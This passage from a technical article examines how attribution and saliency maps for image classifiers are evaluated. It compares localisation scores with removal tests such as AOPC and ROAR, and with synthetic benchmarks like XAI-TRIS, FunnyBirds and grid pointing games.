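If the model uses only the litter box, the first map is exactly right and the third is entirely wrong, yet the third scores higher on every measure. Changing the threshold rule can't fix this, because every threshold above 0 selects the same pixels in a given map. Mass accuracy gives a correct map of the head a perfect score, but it still scores a correct map of the litter box too low.

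Tuning a threshold against the mask can even favor a less accurate explanation. Map A from the earlier sections gives the four object pixels scores of 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and the background 0.1. Suppose the model uses only the pixel at 1.0. A threshold of 0.5 selects exactly that pixel and gets an IoU of 0.25. A threshold of 0.2 adds three pixels that the model ignored and gets an IoU of 1.00, so optimal detection would use 0.2.

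Reviews disagree about what localisation scores measure. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU as measures of faithfulness, which it calls fidelity. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) considers localisation accuracy insufficient because it doesn't measure what drove the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that these scores mix faithfulness with plausibility (agreement with human annotations), and that an unfaithful method can have a perfect IoU. The litter-box example supports the two critical reviews.

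The problem also arises with real data. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans in which earlier researchers could predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A classifier trained on these scans may use evidence from both inside and outside the tumour, so a map that concentrates on the tumour isn't necessarily the more faithful one.

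### The cat and the litter box

The litter box example comes from Lobet and Chiaromonte, who use it to distinguish two properties of an explanation. An explanation is meaningful if it picks out what is relevant to the class, here the cat. It is aligned if it directly underlies the model's prediction. A method that computes its map after the prediction may highlight the cat even though the model relied on the litter box, making the map meaningful but misaligned. Their detection score measures only meaningfulness.

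Alignment requires the prediction to be a simple function of the map and of features that people can interpret. In the PiNets that they trained on images of shapes, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \hat{a} + \hat{b}^2 \sum_i \hat{\pi}_i(x)\, z_i ,$$

where $\hat{\pi}_i(x)$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $z_i$ is the pixel's brightness, and $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$ are learned constants. The map is part of the calculation, but it may still not be meaningful. One PiNet with an unsuitable decoder, the part that produces the map, classified the images accurately, but its maps found the shapes little better than chance.

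Alignment also doesn't show where the evidence came from. The network computes every $\hat{\pi}_i$ from the whole picture, so it could give the cat's pixels high values only because a litter box is present, and the formula would still hold exactly. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore add a criterion called robustness, under which removing the context must not change the map. To test this, they multiply the picture by its map, feed the result back into the network and measure the change in accuracy. A change can also mean that the highlighted pixels weren't sufficient for the prediction, so the test doesn't isolate robustness.

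### A ball in every cat picture

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, compared localisation scores with a test that does use the model. They took 8,545 photographs of cats and dogs and pasted a ball into every cat picture, at a random place beside the cat. They trained two networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1, on these pictures, and two more on the originals. The biased EfficientNet classified 99% of the test pictures correctly with the balls and 74% without them. The biased MobileNet's accuracy fell from 97% to 80%.

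They made maps with Grad-CAM, Score-CAM (a gradient-free relative), Integrated Gradients and LRP, using only pictures that the network had classified correctly. In the networks trained without balls, 0.7 to 0.9 of the attribution for "cat" lay on the cat. In the biased networks this share, the mass accuracy, fell to between 0.2 and 0.5, while the ball's share rose from at most about 0.1 to between 0.3 and 0.8, so the maps reflected the bias. For "dog", mass accuracy was about as high in the biased networks as in the others, and most of the top-ranked pixels also lay on the dog.

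The second test was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which measures how far the model's output falls as someone destroys the highest-ranked parts of the picture. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the original picture and $x^{(p)}$ the picture after $p$ steps. Then

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{P+1} \sum_{p=0}^{P} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(p)}) \right].$$

Schaaf and colleagues replaced a 9-by-9-pixel region with random values at each of 100 steps. A high AOPC means the map's top pixels mattered to the output. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the four methods, and the result of replacing regions in random order.

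| Network | Cat maps | Dog maps | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, trained with balls | 0.11 to 0.72 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, trained with balls | 0.07 to 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.15 | 0.10 |
| EfficientNet, trained without balls | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, trained without balls | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 0.17 |

In the biased EfficientNet, the dog maps lie mostly on the dog, yet destroying their highest-scoring pixels hardly changes the output. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the network outputs "dog" when it detects no ball. The dog's own pixels would then be almost irrelevant, and no pixel in the map could mark the absence of a ball.

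Their explanation fits the biased networks, but the last two rows call for some caution, because networks that had never trained on the balls show the reverse pattern, with almost no effect for cats. This may be because a network with two classes needs positive evidence for only one of them and can treat the other as the default. Or the random patches may look like evidence for the default class and so make up for whatever evidence they destroy. AOPC alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but it does show that high mass and rank accuracy don't guarantee that the highlighted pixels affect the output.

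The two tests also favour different methods. Grad-CAM often had the highest mass accuracy, but its AOPC for cats in the biased EfficientNet was 0.12, compared with 0.72 for Integrated Gradients. For dogs in the unbiased EfficientNet, Grad-CAM had the higher AOPC, at 0.35 compared with 0.18.

In a second experiment with five kinds of fruit, apples appeared only in front of apple trees. Mass accuracy on the apple was about 50 points lower in the biased EfficientNet than in the unbiased one. The low localisation score was correct, because the biased network had come to rely on the tree. But AOPC for the apple maps was also low, at 0.01 to 0.07, below the 0.13 for random order. Small patches of noise can't remove a cue that fills the whole background, so a map that correctly marks such a cue can score too low on AOPC.

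### The limits of removal tests

A more general weakness of tests that destroy pixels is that the model's output may fall simply because a photograph covered in noise or grey patches is unlike anything the model saw in training. A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) tries to avoid this by removing the top-ranked pixels from all the pictures and retraining the model on what remains. If the explanation found the important pixels, the retrained model should be inaccurate.

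Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced a puzzling result of ROAR. When they removed 90% of the pixels, three gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, did worse than a random order. They trace this to negative scores. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves the strongly negative ones in place, and these often lie on the object, so the retrained model can learn the class from them.

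Their alternative keeps the top-ranked pixels and retrains only the model's last layer. They combine it with a test that removes the pixels with the largest absolute values, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves as the removed share goes from 10% to 90%. On ImageNet photographs, Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad by 21.5 to 9.6 with a ResNet-50 network, but SmoothGrad led by 14.4 to 3.3 with a transformer called SwinT. Integrated Gradients usually scores higher than simpler gradient methods, as theory predicts, and Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their tests. This argument is partly circular, since the tests are meant to establish which method is better.

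Removal tests can also miss errors that a mask would catch. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares a focused and an oversized explanation of the same picture of a digit. The insertion score, which measures how quickly the output recovers as pixels return in order of importance, was 0.981 for the focused map and 0.986 for the oversized one. The deletion score, its counterpart for removing pixels, was 0.118 for both. The paper's own measure, which subtracts a penalty for size, was 0.617 for the focused map and −0.019 for the oversized one. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes existing measures as too sensitive to arbitrary design choices for rankings based on them to be trustworthy.

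### Pictures in which the relevant pixels are better known

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth", the features that determine the label in the data and the features that influence the model. Synthetic images can establish the first with certainty, but establishing the second also requires some control over the model.

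Arras and colleagues generated their scenes, so they know for certain which object each question is about. But the network may not use all of that object, and it may use something else.

For *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made 64 by 64 pixel images in which they chose where the class evidence appears. They placed T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background and trained networks to distinguish them. In the simplest version, a T appears near the top left for one class and an L near the bottom right for the other. The empty position is as informative as the filled one, so the mask of informative pixels covers both. No background pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only some of the masked pixels, and that doing so would be equally correct.

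A network may also predict better by using pixels outside the mask. Suppose one pixel holds a signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + n$, and a background pixel holds only the noise, $x_2 = n$. A model can recover the signal exactly by computing $x_1 - x_2$. The second pixel, which has no association with the label, is called a suppressor variable. With $s = 1$ and $n = 3$, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline assigns 4 to the first pixel and −3 to the second. Using absolute values, as Clark and colleagues do, gives a mass accuracy of 4/7, or 0.57. Yet the map is faithful to this model, since setting the second pixel to zero would raise the output from 1 to 4.

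Clark and colleagues count attribution to suppressors as an error because users often want to know which features are related to the label. That goal is reasonable, but it differs from describing the model. The attribution maps for their networks usually scored lower on smoothed backgrounds, where neighbouring pixels share noise, than on backgrounds of independent noise.

FunnyBirds, a data set of computer-generated birds, measures the model's reliance directly. A researcher can render the same bird without its beak or wings, and define the importance of part $S_j$ as

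$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j) .$$

The change in output is easier to interpret because the altered bird is a clean image rather than a damaged photograph. The measurement covers whole parts, so it doesn't establish which pixels within the beak mattered. Removing one part at a time can also miss redundant evidence. If the beak or the wings alone are enough for a full score, removing either one changes nothing, so both get an importance of 0. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this design to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested.

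Grid tests work with ordinary photographs. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged ImageNet photographs in grids of two by two, using only those that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell, so a uniform map gets 0.25. They compared three designs:

- In the grid pointing game (GridPG), the network sees the whole grid, and every cell shows a different class. Nothing prevents it from using another cell. With two breeds of dog in the grid, features of one dog affected the score for the other, and a faithful map should show this.
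- In DiFull, each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own classification output. Other cells can't influence that output, so any attribution to them is certainly wrong.
- In DiPart, only the outputs are separate. A little information can still cross the borders between cells, as it would in an ordinary network.

For DiFull, Rao and colleagues put images of the same class in two opposite corners of the grid. Only one of them could have affected the output, but Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages the gradients over the whole grid before weighting the activations. A test with four different classes can't reveal this error. If Grad-CAM divided its attribution evenly between the two images, it would score 0.50.

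Gradient methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but this is little evidence of their quality, since the gradient for a disconnected cell is zero by construction. On GridPG, their maps of the input pixels were nearly as likely to highlight the wrong cells as the right one. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM normally operates, the two methods located the cell about equally well. Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage in localisation may therefore come from explaining a smaller part of the network. The grids also don't test whether a map highlights the parts of the correct cell that matter. A map that highlights only the sky above a bird gets a full score if the sky is in the bird's cell.

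### Baselines that ignore the model

Another check is to score maps that contain no information about the model. In earlier sections, a guess at the centre of the photograph, a blurred blob and an average of earlier disease masks each beat at least one attribution method.

Those baselines exploit the usual position of the target. Clark and colleagues also used baselines derived from each picture, including its own pixel values and two edge-detection filters. One of the filters, the Laplace filter, outperformed nearly all of the 16 attribution methods on smoothed backgrounds in two of the four tasks. In one of those tasks, the shapes appeared at random positions and angles, so a fixed guess about position would have helped little.

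The filter probably succeeded because the shapes had the sharpest edges. It responds to abrupt changes in brightness, and the researchers had blurred the background far more than the shapes. In the task with random positions, they had also made the shapes stand out strongly so that every type of network could learn to recognise them, and they advise caution about those results. Still, an attribution method that mostly copies edges from the picture would do well on that task whatever the network had learned.

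Later benchmarks have kept such baselines. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) compares attribution maps for brain scans with edge filters and with maps from an untrained network, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) includes both edge filters among the methods it compares. Beating these baselines is weak evidence that a map explains the classifier, because a separate network trained to outline the object would also beat them without explaining the classifier.

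### When a localisation test is informative

Localisation tests are practical because one set of masks serves every model and method, and anyone can repeat the calculation. ROAR instead needs attribution maps for all the training images and a new round of training for each method. Masks also provide a check independent of removal scores. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on insertion and deletion, then compares the maps with object masks to make sure they don't merely exploit those two scores.

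Some researchers defend the tests by making a weaker claim about what they measure. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) treats overlap with an expert's mask as an established measure of plausibility in medical images. It also does not treat its own removal tests on those images as a measure of faithfulness, because the experiment can't separate the effects involved.

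Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose AXE, a test that requires neither masks nor removing inputs. It scores an explanation by how well its top $n$ inputs predict the model's output. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) sets out the principles behind this approach. One is that an explanation should depend on the model being explained, which comparing it with a fixed mask can't test. Another is that changes in how the model treats unrealistic inputs shouldn't affect explanations of realistic ones.

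AXE still requires a cut-off, the number $n$. Also, pixels can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't rely on them. For example, if cats and litter boxes always appear together, the cat's pixels may predict the output of a model that uses only the litter box.

Localisation is most informative when a separate experiment has shown what the model uses, as when Siegel and colleagues blanked out the target region in brain scans. Such an experiment is needed even when researchers plant the cue themselves, as with the networks trained on cats and balls. Without the ball, the biased EfficientNet still classified 74% of the pictures correctly. If cats and dogs were equally common and it got nearly all the dogs right, it recognised about half of the cats from other evidence, which a mask of the ball alone would omit.

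If such an experiment shows that changing the background never affects the output, attribution to the background is an error, and mass accuracy or TAR can measure it. The experiment gives less support to recall and IoU, which also penalise a map for leaving out parts of the object. That penalty is justified only if the model uses those parts. Testing this would require removing each part separately, and also removing parts in combination where the model can use one in place of another.
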